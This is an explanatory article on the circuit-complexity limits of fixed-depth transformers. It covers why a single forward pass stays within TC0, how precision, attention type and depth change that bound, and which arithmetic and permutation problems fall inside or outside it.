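# Circuit-Complexity Limits of Fixed-Depth Transformers and the Computations They Offload to Code

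## What are a forward pass, a circuit and a complexity class?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all of today's large language models, processes text through a fixed number of layers and then predicts the next word or word fragment. Circuit complexity is a branch of theoretical computer science that measures how many logic gates a computation needs and how many of them must operate one after another. Since around 2020, researchers have applied it to transformers to find out what a network of fixed depth can and cannot compute. Their results are particularly relevant to mathematics because a language model can answer a calculation directly, write out intermediate steps, or write a program for an ordinary computer to run, and these methods allow very different amounts of step-by-step computation. How well the theory predicts which calculations gain most from a program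 is a separate and partly empirical question.

### Inside a forward pass

A language model reads its input as a sequence of n tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. Each layer then takes n vectors and returns n new ones. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the two parts of a layer as follows.

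Attention moves information between positions. For each position i, the layer computes a query vector qᵢ, a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ, using matrices learned in training. The score of position j for position i is sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, where d is the length of the key vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ), and the result at position i is the weighted average Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ. In a decoder, the variant that generates text, the average includes only position i and the positions before it. A layer usually runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel.

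The feed-forward network processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix and adds a constant, sets every negative entry to zero, then multiplies and adds again. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a probability for every possible next token. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, ending in one next token.

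The number of layers, usually written L, does not change when the input gets longer. Each layer applies the same stored matrices at every position, so a longer text adds vectors to each layer but does not add layers. A model with 80 layers sends a question of 1,000 tokens and a document of 100,000 tokens through the same 80 layers. The work inside each layer does grow. An attention head computes about half a million scores for the shorter text and about five billion for the longer one. Kolaitis and Sengupta therefore treat L as a constant and do not count the input length n among the transformer's parameters.

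### Three ways to answer

Consider a small exercise: start with 7, square it, keep the remainder on division by 1,009, and do this 1,000 times in all.

In a direct answer, the model outputs the final remainder without writing intermediate steps. If the answer has several digits, the model may need several forward passes, but the only text it can add to the question is the answer.

With chain of thought, the model writes intermediate tokens, here the successive remainders, before it answers. Each new token joins the input of the next forward pass. Inside a decoder, information travels only from earlier layers to later ones, so a result that emerges at the last layer can return to the first layer only as a token in the text. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* recounts how a team at Google showed in 2022 that asking models for step-by-step solutions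 enabled them to solve problems that had seemed out of their reach.

In code execution, the model writes a program, an interpreter outside the model runs it, and the output comes back as text. A three-line loop does the exercise above, and changing one number in it would make it do a million squarings.

### Serial depth and total work

Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, whatever the order. One person working alone does them one after another. But 512 people can add 512 pairs at the same time in the first round, then 256 pairs in the second, and so on, until one total remains after 10 rounds. The total work, or number of operations, is still 1,023, but the serial depth, which is the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before, drops from 1,023 to 10.

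The squaring exercise takes nearly the same total work, but each squaring needs the previous remainder, so the method as stated has a serial depth of 1,000 squarings. The problem itself may not need that depth. The final answer is 7 raised to the power 2¹⁰⁰⁰, reduced modulo 1,009. Because 1,009 is prime, Fermat's little theorem lets us reduce the exponent modulo 1,008, and the standard technique for large powers then finds the answer in fewer than 40 multiplications. A long chain in one algorithm therefore doesn't show that the problem needs one. Showing that requires ruling out every shorter method, which complexity theorists have rarely managed.

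### Circuits and what they measure

Theorists who study transformers mostly set training aside and ask about expressivity, which is whether any setting of the weights computes a given function. Whether training finds such a setting is a separate question, called learnability. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, calls expressivity a prerequisite for trainability. No amount of training can therefore get around a negative result about expressivity, while a positive result leaves open whether any real model learns the solution. A negative result rules out only solving the problem on every input. The computer scientist Daniel Hsu pointed out to Quanta Magazine that a transformer might still handle special cases perfectly well.

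Boolean circuits are the standard of comparison for expressivity. A circuit takes n bits as input and passes them through gates, connected without loops, to a single output bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its one input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, which corresponds to total work. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which corresponds to serial depth. One output bit is enough even for arithmetic, because a separate circuit can compute each binary digit of the result.

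Kolaitis and Sengupta argue that circuits model transformers better than the grammars and automata of classical language theory do, because a transformer computes in parallel and has a fixed depth. An attention head combines all n positions in one layer, much as a gate with n inputs combines them in one step.

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem defined for inputs of every length needs a circuit family, with one circuit for each input length n. Without a further condition, a circuit family can solve some problems that no computer program can. Strobl and colleagues give the example of a problem whose inputs consist only of 1s. There is one such input per length, so each circuit can have the right answer built in. A uniformity condition excludes problems that no program can solve by requiring that some simple procedure can produce a description of the nth circuit from n. The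 usual conditions limit that procedure to a logarithmic amount of memory or time.

Parity, the task of deciding whether the number of 1s among n bits is odd, shows how the choice of gates affects depth. A circuit of two-input gates can combine the bits in pairs, as in the addition example, and its depth grows with log n. A circuit of majority gates needs only constant depth. It can test in parallel, for every k, whether at least k of the bits are 1 (a majority gate does this once some constant inputs are added), then check whether the count equals 1, or 3, or 5, and so on. No circuit family of constant depth and polynomial size computes parity using only AND, OR and NOT gates, even if the AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs. Polynomial size means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

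### The hierarchy of classes

A complexity class is the set of all problems that a given budget of resources can solve. Seven classes matter for transformers, and each contains the one before it:

AC0 ⊂ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ NC ⊆ P

| Class | Problems in it | Proved larger than the class before? |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Solvable by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, with AND, OR and NOT gates of any number of inputs | (smallest class) |
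| TC0 | Solvable by the same circuits with majority gates added, so that they can also count | Yes |
| NC1 | Solvable by polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth whose gates have two inputs | No |
| L | Solvable by a sequential computer with O(log n) bits of working memory, enough for a few counters and pointers into the input | No |
| NL | Solvable with the same memory by a machine that may guess, where one successful run of guesses is enough for a yes | No |
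| NC | Solvable by polynomial-size circuits whose depth grows as a power of log n | No |
| P | Solvable by a sequential computer in polynomial time | No |

The class L is unrelated to the number of layers. The circuit classes here are uniform. Without uniformity, even AC0 would contain problems that no computer can solve, and the chain of inclusions would not hold.

Only the step from AC0 to TC0 is known to be strict. Parity and majority are both in TC0 but not in AC0. From TC0 up, nobody has proved that any two adjacent classes differ, and Kolaitis and Sengupta note in their August 2026 survey that even whether TC0 equals P is open. TC0 matters most for transformers because, under realistic assumptions about numerical precision, a single forward pass computes nothing outside it.

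"Efficiently parallelisable" usually means, formally, that a problem is in NC, but the transformer literature uses the phrase inconsistently. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) uses it for NC1, and *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) uses it for TC0, which is below NC1 in the chain.

### Hard and complete problems

Since theorists cannot separate these classes, they compare problems with one another. A reduction from problem A to problem B rewrites any instance of A as an instance of B with the same answer. B is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if B also belongs to it. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Certain Problems Are Truly Hard* (2022) describes the idea for the larger class NP, where an efficient algorithm for one such problem "could be transformed to do the same for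 others of similar difficulty".

The rewriting must be easy relative to the classes in question. For NC1, it is usually an AC0 reduction, as in *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (2024). Suppose B is NC1-complete under such reductions and has a TC0 circuit family. Then every problem in NC1 also has one, formed by feeding the reduction's output into the circuit for B. Both parts have constant depth, so the combined circuit does too, and NC1 is contained in TC0. Therefore, if TC0 and NC1 differ, B is not in TC0.

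The standard example is composing a long list of permutations of five objects, which David Barrington proved complete for NC1 in 1989. A machine with a fixed number of states can solve this by reading the list from left to right and tracking where each object is. Problems that such machines can solve are called regular languages, and all of them are in NC1. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* notes that it is unknown whether all of them are in TC0.

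Likewise, at the top of the chain, if a P-complete problem had an algorithm in NC, everything solvable in polynomial time would parallelise well. Most researchers doubt that, and they call P-complete problems inherently serial. Some papers on transformers use the phrase more loosely, for any problem believed to be outside TC0, which includes many problems with fast parallel algorithms.

### Two limits on what the theorems say

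Complexity classes describe how the resources a problem requires grow with the input length n, so they set no limit at any single length. For a fixed n, a circuit of depth three can solve any yes-or-no problem, using one AND gate for each input whose answer is yes and an OR gate over all of them. The circuit may need up to 2ⁿ AND gates, and TC0 does not allow exponential growth in size. No result about TC0 therefore implies that a particular model fails on a particular sum, or on all 20-digit sums. The actual values of n and the model's depth also matter. Kolaitis and Sengupta mention a context window of 256,000 tokens, which caps n in a real product. Combining that many items in pairs takes 18 rounds, so a model with 80 layers could have layers to spare for a computation whose depth grows with log n.

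Strobl and colleagues respond to this kind of objection by arguing that maximum input lengths keep growing and that some theoretical limits already seem to matter at modest lengths. They cite experiments in which transformers failed to learn parity on strings of 2 to 50 bits. These failures are weak support for the TC0 limit, because parity is inside TC0 and their survey lists a construction of a transformer that computes it. The failures suggest instead that parity is hard for transformers to learn.

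The other limit is that most of the "cannot" results are conditional. A forward pass provably stays within TC0, but proofs that a given problem lies outside TC0 usually assume that TC0 ≠ NC1, or that some larger pair of classes differ. A few problems are exceptions, such as computing the permanent of a matrix (a relative of the determinant), which is provably outside uniform TC0. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), whose hardness result needs such an assumption, calls the separation widely believed and unproven. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) describes the general difficulty of proving that computational problems are hard.

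Widely held conjectures usually deserve considerable trust, but in October 2026 AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic each claimed that one of its models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how slowly any algorithm must solve certain logical puzzles. Hundreds of studies rely on the hypothesis, according to *Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard's interview with three researchers who were helping to organise an independent review. One of them, Ryan Williams of MIT, had long doubted the hypothesis in public, so the consensus was never complete. The claims do not decide whether TC0 equals NC1, but they are a reason for more caution about treating such assumptions as settled.

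Progress towards proofs of hardness has so far been too small to help. In December 2026, mathematicians noticed that an OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication appeared to contain a new lower bound for general circuits. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that, under this bound, checking a list for duplicates would need at least n(log n)ᵃ gates for some positive constant a, though the proof has not yet been peer reviewed. Earlier bounds of this kind grew only in proportion to n, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026). Even if the proof holds, it separates none of the seven classes, because every circuit class in the chain allows n² gates, or even n¹⁰.

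## Why can a single forward pass compute no more than a constant-depth threshold circuit?

The proof that a single forward pass stays inside TC0 is a method for building circuits. Given a transformer and an input length n, it yields a threshold circuit that produces the same output as the transformer on every input of that length. The proof does not assume that any two complexity classes differ, so the result would hold even if TC0 equaled P. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) gives a method that works for any attention function, including the softmax used in real models.

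### Building the circuit

The recipe assumes log precision, meaning that for an input of length n, the values stored at each position after each layer must fit into c·log n bits, where c is a constant and logarithms are to base 2. That is enough space for the position's own index and pointers to a fixed number of other positions. It is too little for a copy of the whole input once n is large, so the layers have to spread the work over many positions. The functions inside a layer, such as the attention score and the feed-forward network, must also run in O(log n) bits of memory, which is enough for ordinary arithmetic on numbers this short.

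Most of the circuit consists of lookup tables, built like the depth-three circuit in the previous section, with an AND gate for each possible input and an OR gate for each output bit. That design can need 2ⁿ gates for n input bits, but a function of c·log n bits has only 2^(c·log n) = nᶜ possible inputs. For m output bits, the size is therefore at most nᶜ + c·log n + m, however complicated the function is. With n = 1,024 and c = 2, the function has 20 input bits and the table has about a million AND gates.

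Merrill and Sabharwal compute the sums in attention with threshold gates, which are majority gates with an adjustable cut-off. A lookup table for such a sum would be exponentially large, because an attention head adds n terms, one per position, and together these terms have about c·n·log n bits.

The terms are floating-point numbers of the form m·2ᵉ, and the circuit first rescales them all to integers. The exponent e has O(log n) bits, so its value is at most polynomial in n, and each integer has at most polynomially many bits. The task is now to add N integers of N bits each, where N is polynomial in n. A textbook method does this in constant depth:

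1. Cut every integer into blocks of k bits, where k is log N rounded up.
2. For each block position, add up the N blocks by counting. Wire a bit worth 2ⁱ into the counting gates 2ⁱ times, so that the number of 1s that arrive equals the total. Threshold gates can count in constant depth, as in the parity example.
3. Each total has at most 2k bits. The totals of the even-numbered blocks therefore fit side by side without overlapping and form one long number, and those of the odd-numbered blocks form another.
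4. Add these two numbers, which takes only constant depth with AND and OR gates.

The circuit then truncates the result to the permitted number of bits. This loses some accuracy, but the circuit still matches the transformer exactly because Merrill and Sabharwal define the transformer's addition with the same truncation, similar to how real hardware drops small terms.

Write d⊕ for the depth of this addition circuit. One transformer layer then costs the following:

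| Step | Circuit depth |
|---|---|
| Compute the attention score for every pair of positions | 3 |
| Add up the scores to get the normalising constant | d⊕ |
| Multiply each position's vector by its normalised weight | 3 |
| Add up the weighted vectors | d⊕ |
| Apply the feed-forward network and everything else that works on one position at a time | 3 |

Each step runs at all positions and in all heads at once, so adding positions or heads does not add depth. Converting the tokens into vectors at the start adds 3 to the depth. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore conclude that a circuit family of polynomial size and depth 3 + (9 + 2d⊕)d can simulate a log-precision transformer with d layers. For an 80-layer model, the depth is 723 + 160d⊕. The depth does not depend on the input length n. A longer input only makes the circuit wider, because every head has n² scores to compute.

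So far this result is non-uniform, which means it shows only that a suitable circuit exists for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal's main theorem shows that a program with O(log n) bits of memory can print the circuit, at the same depth. To print a lookup table, the program steps a counter through all nᶜ possible inputs and evaluates the function on each, so the functions inside a layer must also run in O(log n) memory. The program pads the sub-circuits to equal sizes so that it can calculate any gate's address instead of storing it.

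The construction relies on little more than the fact that each layer scores all pairs of positions, computes sums and then processes each position separately. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore speculate that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. The construction no longer applies once a model takes its own output as input, because each token it generates starts another forward pass and so adds another stack of layers.

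The converse, that transformers can compute everything in TC0, holds only under extra conditions. Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer with 2d layers that evaluates any threshold circuit of depth d, provided the prompt contains a description of the circuit. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that log-precision transformers capture all of TC0 if the length of their vectors can grow as a power of n. A real model's vectors have a fixed length, so TC0 probably overestimates what a forward pass can compute.

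### How attention and precision move the bound

Theorists also study simpler kinds of attention than softmax. Unique hard attention puts all the weight on a single position with the highest score, and average hard attention splits the weight equally among all positions tied for the highest score. The first three rows of the table below follow Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, and the last two are results from Chiang's *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (2024).

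| Attention | Numerical precision | A forward pass stays inside |
|---|---|---|
| Unique hard | Any rational numbers | AC0 |
| Average hard or softmax | A constant number of bits | AC0 |
| Average hard or softmax | O(log n) bits | TC0 |
| Average hard, without layer normalisation | Exact rational numbers | TC0 |
| Softmax | Polynomially many bits | TC0 |

The circuit needs threshold gates to compute averages. Under unique hard attention, a head copies one vector instead of averaging, so the circuit doesn't need to count.

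Constant precision has a similar effect because attention weights that are too small round to zero. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, show that with p bits per number, at most 2^(2ᵖ) attention weights can be nonzero, however long the text is. A head therefore cannot average over the whole of an arbitrarily long text.

Real models compute with a fixed number of bits, so taken literally this would put them all in AC0, but the restriction applies only to very long texts. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formulas, the common 16-bit format float16 can spread attention evenly over 2²⁶ tokens, about 67 million, and the format bfloat16 over 2¹³⁴. The limit falls within the range of ordinary prompts only with 8-bit numbers, at around 2,048 tokens. Log precision is therefore the better model of current systems, although their precision does not grow with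 n.

Chiang's results largely rule out the possibility that a transformer with exact arithmetic could compute more than one with log precision. For average hard attention, he stores each number as a fraction of two integers. Each layer can lengthen these integers by a factor of n, so after L layers they can have on the order of p·nᴸ bits, where p is the number of bits in the position encodings. This length is still polynomial because L is constant, and constant-depth threshold circuits can add, multiply and divide integers of polynomial length.

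Softmax also needs the exponential function, which Chiang approximates with a truncated Taylor series whose number of terms grows in proportion to the precision. He also shows that a softmax transformer with exact real numbers stays inside TC0 as long as its output separates "yes" from "no" by at least 2^(−q(n)) for some polynomial q. A transformer could escape this bound only if its answers depended on smaller differences, which no physical computer could reliably detect.

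Chiang's circuits also meet a stricter uniformity condition, called DLOGTIME, under which a program must answer any question about a gate in O(log n) time. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* had already met this condition for softmax attention with log precision. Stricter uniformity can remove an assumption from an impossibility result. For example, the proof that TC0 circuits cannot compute the permanent of a matrix works only for circuits that satisfy DLOGTIME uniformity. Under the looser condition in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, concluding that transformers cannot compute the permanent required assuming an unproved separation of complexity classes.

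TC0 with this strict uniformity has an exact counterpart in logic. In first-order logic over strings, a sentence makes claims about positions in the text with the quantifiers "for some position" and "for all positions". Adding a majority quantifier M, "for at least half of all positions", gives a language that defines exactly the problems in TC0. For example, the sentence

M i. a(i) ∧ M j. b(j) ∧ ¬∃k,ℓ. (a(k) ∧ b(ℓ) ∧ ℓ < k)

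says that at least half the positions hold an a, at least half hold a b, and no b comes before an a. It is true of exactly those strings that consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Merrill and Sabharwal show that for every log-precision transformer there is one fixed sentence of this kind that gives the same yes-or-no answer on inputs of every length. One odd consequence is that a transformer's whole computation on an input reduces to finding a single digit of one integer division. The translation goes only one way, and Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many sentences of the logic describe functions that no transformer computes.

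### A lower bound that needs no conjecture

Most results showing that a single forward pass cannot perform a task assume TC0 ≠ NC1 or something similar. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved such a result for one task without an assumption of this kind.

The task is to apply L functions one after another, where L is also the number of layers in the transformer. The prompt gives each function as a table, and after all the tables it gives a starting value and a short query. The model has to look up the starting value in the first function's table, use the result and part of the query to look up an entry in the second, and so on up to the Lth. The tables appear in reverse order, starting with the Lth. Because a decoder's tokens receive information only from earlier tokens, the representations of the Lth table's tokens can't depend on which entry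 the model will need.

Chen and colleagues model the forward pass as communication among players. Each player holds one part of the prompt, each layer is one round, and players exchange messages only through attention. If a layer has H heads of dimension d and each number has p bits, a player receives, for each token it holds, at most 2Hdp bits from each earlier player. Working layer by layer, the proof finds a large set of different last tables that all produce the same messages at the final position. The model must then give the same answer for all of them, although the correct answers differ.

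This argument does not need to assume TC0 ≠ NC1, because it counts only the bits the players communicate and lets them compute anything in private. It does depend on causal masking, the decoder's one-way flow of information. Chen and colleagues show that a comparable bound for an encoder, in which every token attends to every other, would imply new lower bounds for depth-three circuits, which researchers have long been unable to prove. An encoder also needs far fewer layers for this task, a number proportional to log L.

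Under the theorem, an L-layer decoder fails whenever Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)). A decoder with one more layer succeeds, even if Hdp grows only as a power of log n, because each layer can do one lookup. The result is sharp in depth, but it applies only to unrealistically long prompts. For a single layer with 32 heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit numbers, Hdp = 65,536, so the prompt must have at least 2²⁵⁶ tokens. Each further layer raises the exponent sixteenfold. The task is also in TC0, since a constant-depth circuit can easily do a fixed number of lookups. The theorem therefore proves that depth constrains decoders, whether or not the conjectures hold, but it doesn't show that any problem is beyond transformers of every constant depth.

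### Letting the depth grow

If constant depth is the cause of the limit, adding layers as the input gets longer should raise it. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, work out how much a transformer gains when its number of layers grows only in proportion to log n, where n is the input length. They add the layers by running the same block repeatedly (looping).

That is enough to recognise every regular language, including the composition of permutations of five objects, which is outside TC0 unless TC0 = NC1. Each input symbol acts as a function on the machine's states, and composing functions is associative, so the transformer can combine these functions in pairs, as in the addition example. If the layers can differ, 4⌈log n⌉ + 5 of them are enough, where the brackets mean rounding up.

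A transformer with logarithmic depth can also solve graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one node of a graph to another. The transformer first records which nodes are directly linked, then repeatedly joins known paths end to end, doubling the length of path it can detect each time. For a graph with n nodes, this takes 18 + 2⌈log n⌉ layers and n³ padding tokens, which are blank tokens that provide extra space for computation.

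Widening a transformer adds far less power than deepening it. At fixed depth, it stays inside TC0 even if the length of its vectors or the number of padding tokens grows polynomially with n. A transformer of logarithmic depth is still limited to what threshold circuits of logarithmic depth can compute. That class is contained in NC, so such a transformer cannot solve P-complete problems unless NC = P.

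Solving these formulas for input size shows what a fixed number of layers can handle. A model with 32 layers has enough depth to recognize any regular language on strings of up to 64 symbols, and one with 80 layers can do so for strings of up to 262,144. (Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and about 440,000 because they leave out the rounding.) For connectivity, they calculate limits of 128 nodes for 32 layers and 2.1 billion for 80, and call the 80-layer limit practically unbounded.

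That description is too optimistic because the padding tokens take up context. A 256,000-token window has room for a graph of only 63 nodes, for which 30 layers are enough. In this construction, context length therefore limits an 80-layer model long before depth does.

### A real model has a fixed size

The bounds set no limit at any single input length. A sceptic could therefore argue that a large enough model might store the answer to every input that fits its context window, so we learn nothing about it by placing it in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal accept part of this, noting that a transformer might easily solve problems outside TC0 when n is small.

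Realistic numbers make the objection stronger. If a model uses vectors of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each, one vector has 65,536 bits, enough to store a prompt of more than 3,800 tokens at 17 bits per token. The simulation proof assumes that a vector is too small to hold the whole input, which is false for prompts of this length. The constant c would have to be in the thousands, and a lookup table with nᶜ gates would be absurdly large. Chiang's proof avoids this table by building circuits for the arithmetic itself, but it too describes only how circuit size grows with input length.

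A stored table, however, can cover only short inputs, because each additional input bit doubles its size. A trillion 16-bit parameters hold 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Even if a model used every bit to store a yes-or-no answer, the table would cover inputs of at most 43 bits, roughly two six-digit numbers.

In the squaring exercise from the previous section, a modulus of 1,009 allows only 1,009 possible remainders, so a table with 1,009 entries gives the result of 1,000 squarings from any starting point in one step. For a modulus of 300 digits, the same table would need about 10³⁰⁰ entries. A model could answer the small version from memory, so success there would not show that it could handle the large one.

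An asymptotic bound therefore still limits how slowly model size can grow with input length n. If a problem lies outside TC0, no single set of weights solves it at every length, and a fixed-depth model can solve it on longer inputs only if its width grows faster than any fixed power of n. A rule that a model learns from short examples must then fail at some length, although the theorem doesn't determine which.

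Adding depth is much more efficient than adding width for problems that parallelise well. When Merrill and Sabharwal trained small transformers to compose permutations, a model needed about 4.8 more layers to handle sequences twice as long.

For such problems, the limit of TC0 probably matters little in practice for a model with 80 layers. It matters more when a computation has n steps that each depend on the one before, with no shortcut. Even if every layer could carry out ten steps, 80 layers would complete only 800, and a longer chain would need more layers or a way to pass intermediate results back to the first layer.

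## Which mathematical operations fall inside the bound, and which fall outside?

TC0 contains most of the arithmetic that children learn as a series of steps, because that arithmetic needs only constant depth. Some tasks that look simpler, such as keeping track of five objects while someone shuffles them, are probably outside TC0. For each operation, the table below gives a class that contains it, though not always the smallest one known, and shows whether its position relative to TC0 is proved or depends on an unproved separation of classes. Many of the entries come from the list of complete problems in Allender's survey *The Division Breakthroughs*. NC2 is the part of NC in which circuit depth grows no faster than log² n.

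| Operation | Known class | Relation to TC0 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two integers | AC0 | Inside, proved |
| Parity or majority of n bits | TC0, not AC0 | Inside, proved |
| Multiplying two integers; sorting | Complete for TC0 | Inside, proved |
| Dividing two integers; multiplying n integers | Complete for TC0 | Inside, proved |
| Adding n numbers modulo 60 | TC0 | Inside, proved |
| nth power of a matrix of fixed size | TC0 | Inside, proved |
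| Composing n permutations of five objects; evaluating a Boolean formula | NC1-complete | Outside if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Reachability in an undirected graph | L-complete | Outside if TC0 ≠ L |
| Reachability in a directed graph | NL-complete | Outside if TC0 ≠ NL |
| Determinants; linear systems over the rationals | NC2 | Outside if TC0 ≠ NL |
| Linear programming; evaluating a circuit | P-complete | Outside if TC0 ≠ P |
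| Satisfiability of a Boolean formula | NP-complete | Outside if TC0 ≠ NP |
| Permanent of a matrix | #P-complete (a class of counting problems) | Outside uniform TC0, proved |
| Greatest common divisor of two integers | P | Unknown |
| Repeated squaring modulo a large N | P | Unknown |

The conditional entries rest on weaker assumptions further down the table. If TC0 differs from NC1, it also differs from the larger classes L, NL and P, but the reverse does not follow. A proof that TC0 = NC1 would bring the five-object permutations inside the bound, but circuit evaluation might still be outside.

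### Arithmetic in constant depth

A circuit can add two binary numbers by finding all the carries at once, instead of passing them from right to left as the school method does. A position receives a carry exactly when both digits are 1 at some lower position and at least one digit is 1 at every position in between. AND and OR gates can test this for all pairs of positions in parallel. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) therefore lists binary addition as easy even for AC0.

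Multiplying two n-bit numbers means adding n shifted copies of one of them, and the block method from the previous section does this in constant depth with threshold gates. A circuit can sort by comparing every pair of numbers at once, then counting how many are smaller than each number to find its place in the sorted list. Allender notes that multiplication and sorting are complete for TC0 under reductions that may call the problem several times, so they are as hard as anything in the class. Trained models often get long multiplications wrong when they don't write out the steps, but the TC0 bound doesn't explain these errors because multiplication falls inside it.

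Division was much harder to classify. Long division finds one digit at a time, and each remainder determines the next digit. From the 1960s until around 2000, nobody knew whether a machine with O(log n) bits of memory could divide.

The method that settled the question starts by turning division into multiplication. To divide x by y, it scales y by a power of two so that y/2ʲ lies between ½ and 1, and sets u = 1 − y/2ʲ. Then 1/(1 − u) = 1 + u + u² + …, and since u is at most ½, about n terms give n bits of accuracy. Threshold circuits can add the terms in constant depth, so the remaining task is to compute the powers of u, which is a special case of multiplying n n-bit integers.

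For this product, the circuit replaces every integer with its remainders after division by many small primes. For example, 3 × 12 × 25 can be computed with the primes 7, 11 and 13. Modulo 7, the three factors are 3, 5 and 4, which equal 3¹, 3⁵ and 3⁴. Multiplying them means adding the exponents, which gives 3¹⁰. The powers of 3 repeat every six steps modulo 7, so this equals 3⁴, or 4. The same procedure gives 9 modulo 11 and 3 modulo 13. The only number from 0 to 1,000 with the remainders 4, 9 and 3 is 900. With n factors, the circuit handles all the primes in parallel, looks up the exponents in small tables and adds them by counting.

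The difficult step was converting the remainders back into binary. Paul Beame, Stephen Cook and James Hoover found circuits for this in the 1980s, but the circuits contained the product of all the primes. Nobody knew how to compute that product with only logarithmic memory, so there was no simple enough procedure for constructing the circuits. Andrew Chiu found one in his 1995 master's thesis, and in 2001 Bill Hesse extended the result to the strictest usual form of uniformity, the requirement that circuits be simple to construct.

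Hesse, Allender and Barrington published the full proof in 2002, showing that uniform TC0 contains both division and the product of n integers. Their 2014 *Corrigendum to “Uniform constant-depth threshold circuits for division and iterated multiplication”* retracted part of one corollary but not the main theorem.

In *On the Complexity of Algebraic Numbers, and the Bit-Complexity of Straight-Line Programs*, Allender, Balaji and colleagues (2023) construct uniform circuits for division in which no path from input to output passes through more than three majority gates. They also show that uniform TC0 circuits can compute the first n bits of π, and they cite a proof by Emil Jeřábek that such circuits can approximate the roots of any polynomial of fixed degree to n bits.

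### Sixty states and Barrington's theorem

Of two calculations that each update a state n times, one can be inside TC0 and the other outside, even if both have the same number of states. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) illustrates this with two 60-state machines. One adds numbers modulo 60, like a minute hand. The other tracks the order of five objects under even permutations, which are the rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. Half of the 120 permutations of five objects are even, and these 60 form a group called A5. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone without leaving the set.

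In the modulo-60 machine, the order of the inputs does not matter. A circuit can count how often each number from 0 to 59 occurs, multiply each count by its number, add the results and take the remainder after dividing by 60. Each of these operations is in TC0.

Order does matter in A5. *On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization of Selective State-Space Models on Regular Languages* (2024) describes two moves that together generate the whole group. "Swap" exchanges the first object with the second and the third with the fourth, and "cycle" moves the last object to the front. Starting from 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, a swap followed by a cycle gives 4, 1, 0, 3, 2, but a cycle followed by a swap gives 0, 4, 2, 1, 3. Counting how many times each move occurs is therefore not enough to determine the final arrangement.

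A problem can depend on order and still be in TC0. A regular polygon with 30 sides has 60 symmetries, 30 rotations and 30 reflections. The order matters when you combine a list of them, because a reflection reverses the direction of every later rotation. A circuit can handle this in two rounds of counting. It first works out whether an odd number of reflections came before each rotation. It then adds up the rotations modulo 30, giving a minus sign to those that follow an odd number of reflections.

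A group is called solvable if it breaks down like this into a fixed number of layers and order doesn't matter within each layer. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) cites a 1992 theorem that TC0 contains the composition problem for every solvable group. A5 is the smallest non-solvable group.

Barrington proved in 1989 that for any finite non-solvable group, composing a list of its elements is NC1-complete. His proof translates a logical formula into a list of permutations of five objects. Composing the list leaves every object in place if the formula is false, and moves all five around a ring (a five-cycle) if it is true.

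Suppose list P does this for a formula f with the five-cycle σ, and list Q does it for a formula g with the five-cycle τ. The list for "f and g" is then P, Q, P⁻¹, Q⁻¹, where P⁻¹ and Q⁻¹ undo P and Q. If f is false, P and P⁻¹ do nothing, so Q and Q⁻¹ cancel. Likewise, P and P⁻¹ cancel if g is false. If both are true, the list applies σ, τ, σ⁻¹ and τ⁻¹ in turn. Let σ be (1 2 3 4 5), which sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and so on, with 5 going back to 1, and let τ be (1 3 5 4 2). The four steps together give (1 3 2 5 4).

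This is again a five-cycle, so the same trick works at the next level of the formula. In a solvable group, the trick fails after a fixed number of levels because the combination is then always "do nothing", whether the value is true or false. Negation requires only small changes to a list, and "or" can be built from "and" and negation.

Each "and" makes the list at most four times as long as the longer of P and Q, so a circuit of depth d becomes a list of at most 4ᵈ permutations. For d = c·log n, that is n²ᶜ, which is polynomial in n. Composing permutations of five objects is therefore as hard as any problem in NC1.

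NC1-complete problems still parallelise extremely well. Composing 1,000 permutations from A5 in pairs, like the additions in the first section, takes 10 levels, and composing a million takes 20. Each composition is a lookup in a table of 3,600 entries, one for every pair of elements of A5. Merrill and colleagues call such problems inherently sequential, which is true only in the looser sense of the phrase.

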